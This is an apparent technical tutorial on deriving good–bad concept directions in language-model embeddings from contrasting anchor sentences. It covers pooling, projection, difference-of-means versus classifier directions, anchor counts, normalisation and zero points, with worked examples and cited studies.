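# Building Good–Bad Directions in Embedding Space from Contrasting Anchor Sentences

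## Embeddings, directions and projections

A good–bad direction is a line through the space in which a language model represents text. Sentences describing good conduct should fall towards one end and sentences describing bad conduct towards the other. To find the direction, researchers collect a set of sentences for each end, convert every sentence into a list of numbers, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. Any further sentence's score is its position along this direction. Computing the direction is much easier than showing that it tracks moral evaluation, because it may instead track something that tends to accompany moral evaluation, such as pleasant wording or a particular subject.

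### From a sentence to a vector

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in a fixed table, then passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "bank" is different beside "river" than beside "loan". The last layer still outputs one vector per token, which gives a twelve-token sentence twelve vectors, but comparing sentences requires a single vector for each sentence.

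Pooling combines a text's token vectors into one vector. Mean pooling averages them, while max pooling keeps the largest value in each coordinate. A third method takes the vector at a single position, usually that of a special marker that opens or closes the text. The resulting vector is the text's embedding, and a model that outputs one embedding per text is an encoder. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three encoders of different sizes, whose embeddings have 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 numbers. All three use the last layer's vector at an end-of-text marker.

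Pooling alone does not guarantee a useful embedding. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested how well the closeness of two sentence vectors from BERT, a 2018 language model, matched human ratings of the sentences' similarity. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement in rank, averaging BERT's token vectors scored 54.8 across seven datasets, and using the vector at the opening marker scored 29.2. Averaging vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 61.3. Reimers and Gurevych then trained BERT further on labelled pairs of sentences, with mean pooling as the default, and its score rose to 74.9.

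A pooled embedding is a weighted average, and *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that such averaging inevitably dilutes the meaning of a text with several sentences. One cruel act in an otherwise neutral paragraph may therefore move the embedding only slightly.

### Length, dot product, cosine similarity and projection

Four operations do all the work, and they run the same way in two dimensions as in four thousand.

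The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Normalising a vector means dividing it by its length, which gives a unit vector that points the same way and has length 1. Normalising (3, 4) gives (0.6, 0.8).

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The dot product grows when the vectors point in more similar directions, but also when either vector gets longer, so a large dot product doesn't necessarily mean that the directions are similar.

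Cosine similarity removes the ambiguity by dividing the dot product by both lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) leaves the cosine at 0.96.

Projection measures how far a vector extends along a given direction. It is the dot product of the vector with the unit vector in that direction. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the vector (4, 3) has projection 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, and its double (8, 6) has projection 9.6. The vector (−3, 1) has projection −1.8 + 0.8 = −1.0, which puts it on the other side of the origin. Projection therefore depends on the length of the text's vector, while cosine similarity does not. The two are equal when every embedding has length 1. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline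 (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, use cosine similarity to place words on scales such as kind–cruel, and describe it as the projection of one normalised vector on another.

### A concept as a direction

This method assumes that the difference between good and bad conduct corresponds to a direction in embedding space. The assumption rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains this as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's vector space, and that a text's vector is roughly a sum of these directions in different amounts. In the classic example from word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is approximately the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so a single direction seems to represent the difference in gender regardless of the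 starting word. If good and bad conduct also differ by a constant step, projecting a text's vector onto that direction can measure the difference.

The linear representation hypothesis fails for some concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others place numbers on a spiral. Projecting a circle onto any straight line puts points from opposite arcs in the same place, so the projection can't distinguish them. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it allows for features that are not linear.

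Lee and colleagues propose instead that a claim of linearity should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the texts used to test it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) reaches a similar view by a different argument and calls the hypothesis a family of hypotheses. Two of the survey's examples show why such details matter. GloVe vectors solved 75 per cent of one set of word analogies but under 30 per cent of a larger set. In a model trained on records of the game Othello, researchers first tried a linear readout of the board as "black or white", which reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. A linear readout of "mine or yours" reached 99 per cent, which showed that the model did encode the board linearly.

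A good–bad direction has both problems. The survey lists evidence that a model represents the sentiment of film reviews linearly, but that is not evidence about how it represents fairness or cruelty, and "morally good" may be the wrong description of what the model encodes. Subtracting one average from another gives a direction for any two sets of sentences whose averages differ, even two sets of recipes, so getting a direction does not rule out either problem.

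Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (someone can read the concept off the vector) from its use (the model's later computation depends on it). Even when the readout succeeds, a score along a direction is evidence only of formation.

### From rating scales to word pairs

The idea of placing meanings on a line between opposites is older than language models. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) set out the semantic differential, a method in which people rate words on scales between opposed adjectives, such as sweet–bitter or fair–unfair. Ratings on different scales tend to rise and fall together. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated measurements, reduced the scales to three dimensions: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). Evaluation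 was the strongest and, according to the reference article *Semantic differential*, accounted for most of the variance in the ratings. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) also found that evaluation was the strongest dimension, both in a recent survey and in scales they constructed inside language models.

That result suggests that good–bad is among the easiest contrasts to find in language. But evaluation in Osgood's sense covers a sunny day as well as an honest act. Psychologists call this general pleasantness or unpleasantness valence, and moral evaluation is at most a part of it. A direction drawn between "good" and "bad" texts will probably pick up a lot of valence unless someone takes care to exclude it.

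Most later work moves from rating scales to vector arithmetic by copying the gender direction that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) built in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They used word vectors of 300 numbers each, which an earlier program had learned from Google News articles, and normalised every vector to length 1. For each of ten word pairs, among them she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, they subtracted the second word's vector from the first word's. One direction, the first principal component, accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, and they took it as the gender direction.

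Bolukbasi and colleagues needed ten pairs because no single pair differs only in gender. "Man" can also mean humanity, or be a verb, as in "man the station", and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "grandfather a regulation", while "grandmother" cannot. When they sorted words that are gendered by definition according to which member of a pair was closer, they got 92 per cent right using she–he but only 75 per cent using Mary–John. In a separate test, they projected the names of occupations onto the she–he difference alone. "Homemaker" and "nurse" were at one extreme, and "maestro" and "skipper" at the other. The positions correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' judgements of which jobs carry a gender stereotype, even though nobody had trained the direction on occupations.

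### Why sentences replaced words

Single words work fairly well for measuring gender, since "she" seldom refers to a different sex in a different context. They don't work well for judging conduct, because whether an action is good or bad often depends on the words that follow the verb. A table of fixed word vectors has only one entry for "kill", so the word gets the same score whatever comes after it.

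Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, asked 29 students yes-or-no questions about whether one should do certain things, and put the answers on a scale from −1 (everyone says no) to 1 (everyone says yes). Killing got −0.9, killing people −1.0 and killing time 0.3. Helping got 0.7, and helping a thief −0.7. A score for the verb alone would be badly wrong for at least one of its phrases. Schramowski and colleagues therefore moved from word vectors to pooled sentence embeddings. Their BERT scores separated the phrases in much the same way, giving −0.9 for killing, −1.0 for killing people and 0.4 for killing time.

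The difference between two sentence embeddings can include more than the intended contrast. The words "she" and "he" differ in little besides gender, but a sentence about good conduct and one about bad conduct can also differ in length, setting, tone and half their vocabulary.

### Encoder outputs and activations

Evidence about evaluative directions comes from two kinds of vector, and findings about one do not automatically hold for the other.

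An encoder produces a single embedding, and its makers have usually trained it so that cosine similarity between embeddings reflects similarity of meaning. A model that generates text has no such embedding, only activations, which are the vectors it computes for every token at every layer. A researcher must therefore choose which layer and which token to read. Kozlowski and Boutyline used layer 40 of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, halfway through the model, where each vector holds 8,192 numbers. The choice of layer matters because, as Lee and colleagues report, experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, although the mathematical arguments for expecting it apply only to the last layer.

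Many studies take a sentence's embedding from its last token. In a generative model, each token receives information only from those before it, so only the last token draws on the whole sentence, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains. That paper scored sentences for environmental, social and governance content, three categories that investors use. The last token worked best for environmental content, while max pooling worked best for the other two. Which method is best in general remains unsettled. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 pooling strategies, including averages over content words only.

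There is firmer evidence for scoring texts at the same token position used to estimate the direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimated directions at the last token, then applied them to every token and kept the maximum score, which lowered accuracy. The paper concludes only that last-token directions failed to transfer to other positions, since it did not try estimating directions from all the tokens.

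The distinction between encoders and generating models is less sharp than the terms suggest. Zhang and colleagues made their encoders by further training generating models until the embeddings of matching texts had high cosine similarity. That training is the main difference between an encoder's embedding and a raw activation. An encoder is convenient for scoring texts in bulk, while a generating model permits steering, in which a researcher adds the direction to the activations and checks whether the output changes.

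### The procedure in five steps

The same recipe serves for both kinds of vector. The numbers below are invented and two-dimensional.

1. Choose anchor sentences for each pole, for example "She returned the lost wallet" for good and "She kept the lost wallet" for bad.
2. Embed every anchor with the same model and the same pooling. Suppose two good anchors land at (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two bad ones at (0, 2) and (2, 0).
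3. Average each set. The good centroid is (4, 5) and the bad centroid is (1, 1).
4. Subtract the bad centroid from the good one and normalise. The difference of means is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the evaluative direction is (0.6, 0.8).
5. Score a new text by embedding it in the same way and taking the dot product with the direction. A sentence at (4, 3) has a projection score of 4.8. The good centroid scores 6.4 and the bad centroid 1.4, so the sentence lies nearer the good end, though with both centroids above zero the plus sign alone would not have shown it.

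## Averaging anchor sentences into one direction

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the embeddings of n positive anchors and q₁, …, qₘ the embeddings of m negative ones. The two centroids are then:

μ₊ = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n and μ₋ = (q₁ + … + qₘ) / m

With double bars for length, the evaluative direction v is:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difference of means as a closed-form method, which means a formula gives the answer directly, without training. The length ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ is worth recording before dividing by it, because it equals the gap between the average projection scores of the two anchor sets.

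With equal numbers of anchors, a researcher can also pair them off, subtract within each pair, and average the differences:

μ₊ − μ₋ = [(p₁ − q₁) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)] / n

The average of the paired differences p − q equals μ₊ − μ₋ however the anchors are paired, because every pairing adds all the p's and subtracts all the q's. Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, use the paired form to grade the urgency of cancer patients' search queries. Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025), in *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, use single words as anchors, subtract every negative word from every positive one, and average the results. This also equals μ₊ − μ₋, even when the sets differ in size. Scaling each difference to length 1 before averaging breaks the equality, because pairs that are close together then count as much as pairs that are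 far apart.

### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding tracks evaluation, the second the subject of money and the third the subject of promises. If the positive anchors lie at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the negative anchors at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), then each pole has one sentence about money and one about promises. All four vectors have length 1.

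The positive centroid is (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) and the negative centroid is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4). Their difference is (0.2, −0.1, −0.1), which has length √0.06, or about 0.245. Dividing by that length gives the direction (0.82, −0.41, −0.41). Both positive anchors score 0.41 along it and both negative anchors score 0.16, a gap of 0.245.

Pairing by subject gives the differences (0.2, −0.2, 0) for money and (0.2, 0, −0.2) for promises. Each includes a component specific to its subject, so the cosine between them is only 0.5, but each has a cosine of 0.87 with their average, (0.2, −0.1, −0.1). Pairing across subjects gives (0.2, 0.6, −0.8) and (0.2, −0.8, 0.6), in which the change of subject is much larger than the change of evaluation. These differences have the same average, but each has a cosine of only 0.24 with it. With these four anchors, the choice of pairs does not affect the final direction,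 but a single matched pair approximates that direction far better than a single mismatched pair.

The two subject coordinates keep a weight of −0.41 even after averaging because every anchor is scaled to length 1, so a larger first coordinate leaves less length for the other two.

### How fast the noise averages out

Averaging works because the sentences in a set share an evaluation but differ in almost everything else. One mentions a wallet, another a promise, and a third is in the past tense. These details shift the embeddings in different directions, and the shifts largely cancel in the centroid. In *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) built a sentiment direction from 204 positive and 168 negative sentences. They explicitly assumed that everything except sentiment would average out as random noise with a mean of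 zero.

An idealised calculation shows how many anchors this takes. Suppose the true centres of the two poles are a distance D apart, and each anchor's embedding is the centre of its pole plus a noise vector. The noise vectors are independent, average to zero, and have root-mean-square length s (the square root of their average squared length).

1. Averaging n independent noise vectors divides their mean squared length by n, so each centroid carries noise of mean squared length s²/n.
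2. Subtracting one centroid from the other adds the two contributions, which makes 2s²/n.
3. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the estimated difference therefore has length of about √(D² + 2s²/n).
4. The part of the estimate that lies along the true direction is still about D, so the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is about D / √(D² + 2s²/n).

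Matched pairs reduce the noise further, because the two sentences in a pair share part of their noise and subtraction removes the shared part. If the noise vectors within a pair have correlation r, the noise term shrinks from 2s²/n to 2s²(1 − r)/n. The table gives the cosine between the estimated and true directions for embeddings of length 1, using the invented values D = 0.3 and s = 0.8.

| Anchors per pole | Independent anchors | Matched pairs, r = 0.75 |
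|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

With r = 0.75, ten matched pairs give the same accuracy as forty independent anchors per pole. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes 132 independent anchors per pole, or 33 matched pairs. The result depends only on r and the ratio of s to D, so halving the gap between the poles quadruples the number of anchors needed. A subtle contrast, such as tactless against tactful, therefore needs many more anchors than a stark one, such as murder against rescue.

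With n positive and m negative anchors, the noise term is s²/n + s²/m, so enlarging only one set soon stops helping. Ten positive anchors and a thousand negative ones give a cosine of 0.76, and adding more negative anchors would barely raise it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study a similarly lopsided design, which compares a fixed set of examples of a concept, such as striped images, with randomly drawn reference examples. They prove that the variance of the resulting direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, both for the difference of means and for several trained classifiers. Their experiments on images, tables and text agree. But because they hold the concept examples fixed, this variance doesn't include the error from the choice of those examples.

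Real embeddings violate the assumptions behind the calculation. They tend to concentrate in a few directions, so the noise may lie partly along the true direction instead of at right angles to it. Anchors that share an author or describe the same situation are also not independent, so averaging a hundred of them may reduce noise only as much as averaging far fewer independent anchors.

A researcher who doesn't know D and s can split the anchors into two halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine between the two. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) did this for sentiment in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. Each pair had a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic, and they kept all the pairs on a topic in the same half. With 28 pairs in one half and 32 in the other, the cosine between the two English directions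 was 0.74 to 0.87, depending on which of four language models supplied the activations. In the idealised model, the cosine between two independent estimates is the square of each one's cosine with the true direction. Under this model, each English half would have a cosine of about 0.86 to 0.93 with the true direction, and all 60 pairs together would reach about 0.92 to 0.96.

The same number of pairs gave much less stable directions in other languages, with agreement of 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. No fixed number of anchors is therefore enough for every model and language. Lyngbaek and colleagues give no minimum and leave to future work how stable their direction is with fewer anchors.

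### Differences that averaging cannot remove

The "true direction" in this calculation is the one that an unlimited supply of similar anchors would give, which may not match the intended concept. If the positive anchors are usually longer than the negative ones, the effect of length points the same way in most pairs, so averaging preserves it along with the difference between good and bad.

In the formula, such a recurring difference adds a constant vector b to the gap between the poles. More anchors shrink the noise term but leave b unchanged. If b is at right angles to the evaluative difference and has length 0.3, the same as D, the cosine with the intended direction cannot exceed 0.71, however many anchors are used. Řeháček and colleagues name three differences that can accumulate in this way: sentence length, register (how formal the wording is), and patterns typical of the model that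 generated the sentences.

Said and colleagues built a second direction for sentence length by comparing pairs above and below the median word count, then measured its overlap with the sentiment direction. In an extreme case, one model's activations for Yoruba, the overlap was 0.997, so the supposed sentiment direction was almost purely a measure of length. Yet the sentiment directions from the two halves agreed closely, at 0.943. Said and colleagues now reject any layer where the overlap with length reaches 0.15, but they acknowledge that this check catches only one source of bias.

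Wording can have the same effect. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a language model represents that it is being tested. He wrote six announcements of a test and six of ordinary use, and put identical task texts inside all 36 pairings. Directions from the same pairing but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairings had a cosine of only 0.37, although all were meant to capture the same concept. About 27 per cent of the variance among the directions was common to all the wordings, and nearly all the rest came from the particular phrases Noël chose.

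The noise formula explains this pattern. Identical task texts make the correlation r within a pair almost 1, so the noise nearly disappears, and in Noël's design a single task text recovered a combination's direction at 0.99. The fixed wording stays in b, and adding task texts does not remove it. Another researcher's contrasting prompts varied in surface form, and adding items did help there: one item recovered the full direction at only 0.14, while directions from separate halves of the set agreed at 0.93. Writing a hundred anchors from the template "It was kind of her to …" and a hundred from "It was cruel of her to …" would produce a very stable direction, but it would include the difference between those two phrases. With ten templates of ten sentences each, the peculiarities of each phrase could cancel.

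### Training a classifier instead

A linear classifier can also produce a direction from the same two labelled sets. Logistic regression, the usual choice, learns a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum separates positive from negative anchors as well as possible, and the vector of weights is the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the classifier, which takes every anchor's position into account, with the difference of means, which depends only on the two centroids. A classifier may therefore separate the sets better when the anchors spread unevenly around their centroids.

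A classifier fitted by least squares has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much the coordinates vary together. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that this direction matches the difference of means only when the noise is equal in all directions. Otherwise, it tilts away from directions with more noise and towards those with less.

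Suppose the centroids differ by (1, 1), and the noise has variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The difference of means weights both coordinates equally, while the classifier's weights are proportional to (1, 0.25) because the second coordinate is noisier. The two directions have a cosine of 0.86. The centroids are 0.89 standard deviations apart along the difference of means and 1.12 apart along the classifier's direction, so the classifier separates these two sets better.

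A classifier can also give weight to a coordinate on which the poles don't differ. If the centroids differ by (1, 0), and the noise in the two coordinates has equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the classifier's weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). If the second coordinate tracks sentence length, the classifier is subtracting the influence of length from the first coordinate. This correction improves accuracy on texts like the anchors, but it may be wrong for new texts where length and the first coordinate are related differently.

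The classifier gives what Fel and colleagues call a "filter", the direction along which a concept is easiest to detect. The difference of means gives what they call a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In two-dimensional simulations where the true concept direction was known, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) likewise found that classifier weights deviated from it, while a pattern-based estimate recovered it. The pattern is the more natural choice for describing how a model represents the good–bad contrast or for steering the model. The filter is a stronger candidate when the only aim is to sort texts that resemble the anchors.

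A classifier needs more data or tighter constraints than the difference of means. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the covariance matrix Σ has over half a million distinct entries, and a few hundred anchors cannot determine them. A classifier can also separate the anchors easily when coordinates far outnumber examples, so perfect training accuracy is weak evidence that its direction is good. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained logistic regression on 148 concepts under those conditions, and every training example was classified correctly for every concept. Researchers therefore usually penalize large weights and test the classifier on texts not used in training.

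In practice, the two methods often produce similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them in two language models. For compassion, the average cosines between the two methods' directions were 0.99 and 0.98. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in one model and 0.80 in the other, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable when the examples overlap more, because it directly optimises their separation.

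Said and colleagues' results, by contrast, favour the difference of means on stability. Across all 23 combinations of model, language and pooling that they could compare, directions from separate halves of the data agreed better when computed by the difference of means than by logistic regression. The confidence interval for this advantage excluded zero in 17 of the 23. Classifiers could also predict sentiment where the difference of means was very unstable. For one model in Yoruba, the mean-difference directions agreed at only 0.10, yet a classifier labelled 62.5 per cent of held-out messages correctly, against 50 per cent by chance. Accurate prediction therefore does not show that a direction is reproducible.

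There is little evidence that a trained classifier scores texts better than the difference of means. Řeháček and colleagues tried both methods on an axis for how emotionally loaded the topic of a patient's query is. The classifier scored 0.58 for agreement with oncologists' grades and the difference of means scored 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The comparison used 89 queries, and elsewhere the same paper describes the classifier as no improvement. For a few dozen or a few hundred anchors, the difference of means is the safer default because it has no settings to tune and has varied less from sample to sample.

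### Fitting the axis to human ratings

Anchor sets treat every positive sentence as equally good and every negative one as equally bad. Human ratings are more informative because they can place a white lie between a kindness and a fraud. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) tested whether ratings lead to better axes, using single words and properties such as how dangerous an animal is or how much wealth clothes suggest.

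Erk and Apidianaki's simplest fitted axis f minimises the squared error between each word's dot product with f and its rating, after allowing for a change of scale and zero point. A combined version also penalises f for pointing away from the anchor words' difference-of-means axis, and treats those words as extra examples with extreme ratings. They then measured how often each axis put two words in the same order as the human raters, using pairs with at least one held-out word. Random guessing gets about half of these pairs right.

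With GloVe word vectors, the anchor words alone reached 0.64, the ratings alone 0.54, and the combination 0.80. The ratings alone failed because most categories had only about 50 rated words while the vectors had 300 coordinates, so many axes fit the training ratings perfectly. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by scrambling the ratings, which the axis still fit perfectly in every case. Adding the anchor words ruled out most of those meaningless axes.

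Adding ratings to the anchor words helped most where the anchor words alone did badly. Accuracy rose by 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of cases with the weakest anchor axes and by 1.7 points in the fifth with the strongest. It went from 0.46 to 0.78 for the speed of sports and stayed at 0.87 for the gender of first names. For the formality of words in GloVe, the combination did slightly worse than the anchors alone (0.69 against 0.73). If good–bad is as easy to find in embeddings as its prominence in rating studies suggests, the gain from adding ratings could be small.

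Neu and colleagues replaced the squared error with a ranking loss. For any two words that raters placed clearly apart, this loss penalises the axis unless the higher-rated word scores higher by a set margin. They compared it with the earlier methods on the same collection of ratings:

| Axis | Held-out pairs only | Including pairs with training words |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor words only | 0.629 | 0.631 |
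| Erk and Apidianaki's combined axis | 0.701 | 0.779 |
| Ranking axis, without anchor words | 0.703 | 0.797 |

The left-hand column is the stricter test because the axes were fitted to the training words. On that test, adding ratings improves the anchor axis by about 7 percentage points, half the gain in the right-hand column. The ranking axis orders held-out words about as well as the combined axis without using any anchors, which the squared-error method could not do.

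For moral evaluation, a fitted axis would need ratings of perhaps several dozen sentences, and someone would have to choose the raters. Erk and Apidianaki caution that averaging over raters can hide legitimate differences between them, which is a larger concern for the wrongness of an act than for the size of an animal. Ratings used to fit the axis also can't be used to test it. People may also find an abstract property hard to rate. When Neu and colleagues predicted the grammatical behaviour of verbs, axes built from anchor words did considerably better than direct human ratings of how deliberate or how complete the verb's action was. But they had selected the anchor words for their fit to the same grammatical data, which gave those axes an advantage.

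## Normalising the vectors and setting the zero point

A longer embedding counts for more in an average and gets a more extreme projection score. Normalising each embedding or each pair difference can change the direction, while normalising the final direction only rescales the scores.

### What each normalisation changes

Dividing the difference of means by its length divides every score by the same positive number, so the texts stay in the same order. In the three-dimensional example from the previous section, the undivided difference (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) gives the positive anchors a score of 0.10 and the negative anchors 0.04, while the unit direction gives them 0.41 and 0.16. The unit direction is more convenient because its scores are distances in the embedding space.

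Normalising the pair differences has a larger effect. Suppose one pair of anchors differs by (0.6, 0) and another by (0, 0.2). The differences sum to (0.6, 0.2), which lies 18 degrees from the first axis because the first difference is three times as long as the second. Normalising them first gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose sum lies at 45 degrees.

Published work differs on whether to normalise the difference vectors before averaging them. Kozlowski and colleagues use ten antonym pairs for each scale and normalise each difference first. *Semantic projection* (2018), which uses word vectors to place objects on scales such as size, averages the nine unnormalised differences between "large", "big", "huge" and "small", "little", "tiny". *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) builds each direction from one adjective and its antonym, and with a single pair,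 normalising doesn't change the direction.

The weighting matters because differences on the same scale agree only loosely. In *Semantic projection*, one difference had an average cosine of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight. Normalising limits how much a pair distorts the direction when its sentences are far apart because they concern different subjects, but it weakens the clearest evidence in the set when a pair such as murder–rescue is far apart because its evaluative contrast is strong. The plain average seems better for carefully matched pairs, where a short difference probably contains little signal and normalising would amplify its noise. Anyone unsure of the matching can compute both directions and take the cosine between them.

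Most encoders return embeddings that are already normalised. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, ran 200 sentences through each of 29 encoders, and 28 returned vectors of length 1. The exception, a multilingual MiniLM model, returned vectors with an average length of about 4.3. Activations from a generative model are not guaranteed to have length 1, so the researcher has to decide whether to normalise them.

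Whether to normalise also matters in scoring, because projection scores and cosines can rank texts differently when the embeddings vary in length. Some evidence favours the cosine. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models by how well their rankings of sentence pairs matched human labels. The raw dot product did worst, with a rank correlation 0.082 lower than the cosine's, and matched the cosine only when every vector had length 1. The experiment compared texts with each other instead of projecting them on a direction, but it suggests that length adds more noise than meaning.

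### Where zero falls

A projection score of zero means only that the text's embedding is at right angles to the direction. The procedure does not make zero the boundary between good and bad. In the three-dimensional example, all four anchors score above zero, including the two bad ones.

A more natural boundary is the midpoint between the centroids, (μ₊ + μ₋) / 2. Its score is:

(μ₊ + μ₋) · (μ₊ − μ₋) / (2‖μ₊ − μ₋‖) = (‖μ₊‖² − ‖μ₋‖²) / (2‖μ₊ − μ₋‖)

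The cross terms cancel, so the midpoint's score is the difference between the squared lengths of the two centroids, divided by twice the distance between them. The score is therefore zero only if the centroids have the same length.

In the example, the squared lengths are 0.82 and 0.68 and the distance is 0.245, so the midpoint scores about 0.29. A sentence at (0.70, 0.71, 0) scores about 0.28, which puts it slightly on the bad side of the midpoint, even though its positive score could be read as mild approval. Subtracting the midpoint's score from every score corrects the sign. The positive anchors move to 0.12, the negative anchors to −0.12, and the sentence to just below zero.

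The midpoint between the good and bad anchors depends on which anchors were chosen, so it need not be morally neutral. If the bad anchors describe atrocities and the good ones describe small courtesies, a petty theft may score as good. A researcher who wants zero to mean "neither good nor bad" can score a set of neutral sentences and subtract their average score instead, but must then decide which sentences are neutral.

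### Centroid length as a measure of coherence

The centroids can differ in length even when every anchor has length 1, because averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions. For n unit-length anchors whose average cosine with one another is c, the squared length of the centroid is:

‖μ‖² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c

The 1/n comes from each anchor's cosine of 1 with itself. In the example, the two positive anchors have a cosine of 0.64, which gives 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82, and the two negative ones have a cosine of 0.36, which gives 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68. The midpoint scores above zero only because the good anchors resemble each other more than the bad ones do. If a researcher illustrates bad conduct with theft, cruelty, fraud and neglect but good conduct only with honesty, the more varied bad anchors will have the shorter centroid, and the midpoint will again score above zero.

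Statisticians call the length of an average of unit vectors the mean resultant length, R. It affected a comparison of ethical theories by Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics*. They took encyclopedia entries on virtue ethics, deontological ethics (which judges acts by duties and rules) and consequentialism (which judges them by their results), and measured how close each was to the preamble and to the provisions of the European Union's AI Act. Eight encoders embedded every sentence. One measure took the cosine between the centroids of two documents, and another averaged the cosines of all pairs of sentences drawn from the two documents. With unit-length embeddings, the measures differ by exactly the coherence of the documents:

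average pairwise cosine = R_A × R_B × cosine between centroids

For one encoder, an SBERT model, the entry on virtue ethics had the highest R, at 0.602, against 0.572 for consequentialism and 0.561 for deontology. The cosine between the preamble's centroid and the entry's centroid was 0.351 for virtue ethics and 0.361 for consequentialism, so consequentialism ranked higher. Multiplying each cosine by its entry's R gives 0.211 and 0.206, which reverses the order. The preamble's own R multiplies both and so cannot affect their order. Across the eight encoders and two sections of the Act, consequentialism ranked above virtue ethics in all 16 comparisons by centroid cosine, but in only 10 by average pairwise cosine. Deontology ranked first every time because its lead was too large for differences in R to overturn.

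The same factor affects projection scores. The dot product of a unit-length text vector with a centroid is the centroid's length times the cosine between them, so a text at the same angle to both centroids still scores higher for the more coherent pole. Normalising the two centroids before subtracting them gives their midpoint a score of exactly zero, but it also changes the direction, by 19 degrees in the three-dimensional example. Subtracting the midpoint's score instead corrects the zero point without changing the direction.

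Unequal numbers of anchors cause a further error through the 1/n term. Suppose there are 10 positive and 1,000 negative anchors, the average cosine between different anchors in each set is 0.5, and the centroids are 0.3 apart. The centroids' squared lengths are then 0.55 and 0.5005, so their midpoint scores 0.08 although the two sets are equally varied. This offset comes from the positive anchors' similarity to themselves, which carries more weight in a small set, and new texts do not share it. New positive texts would average about 0.07 and new negative texts about −0.07, so a typical good text would fall below the midpoint. Estimating the zero point from labelled texts that were not used to build the direction avoids this error.

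### Anisotropy and the common mean

Anisotropy is the tendency of embeddings to crowd into a few directions. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two standard measures of it: the average cosine between randomly paired texts, and the length of the average embedding divided by the average length of the embeddings. Both are near 0 for evenly spread vectors and near 1 for extremely crowded ones. For unit-length embeddings, the second measure is the length of the mean embedding, and its square approximately equals the first measure, by the formula for centroid length.

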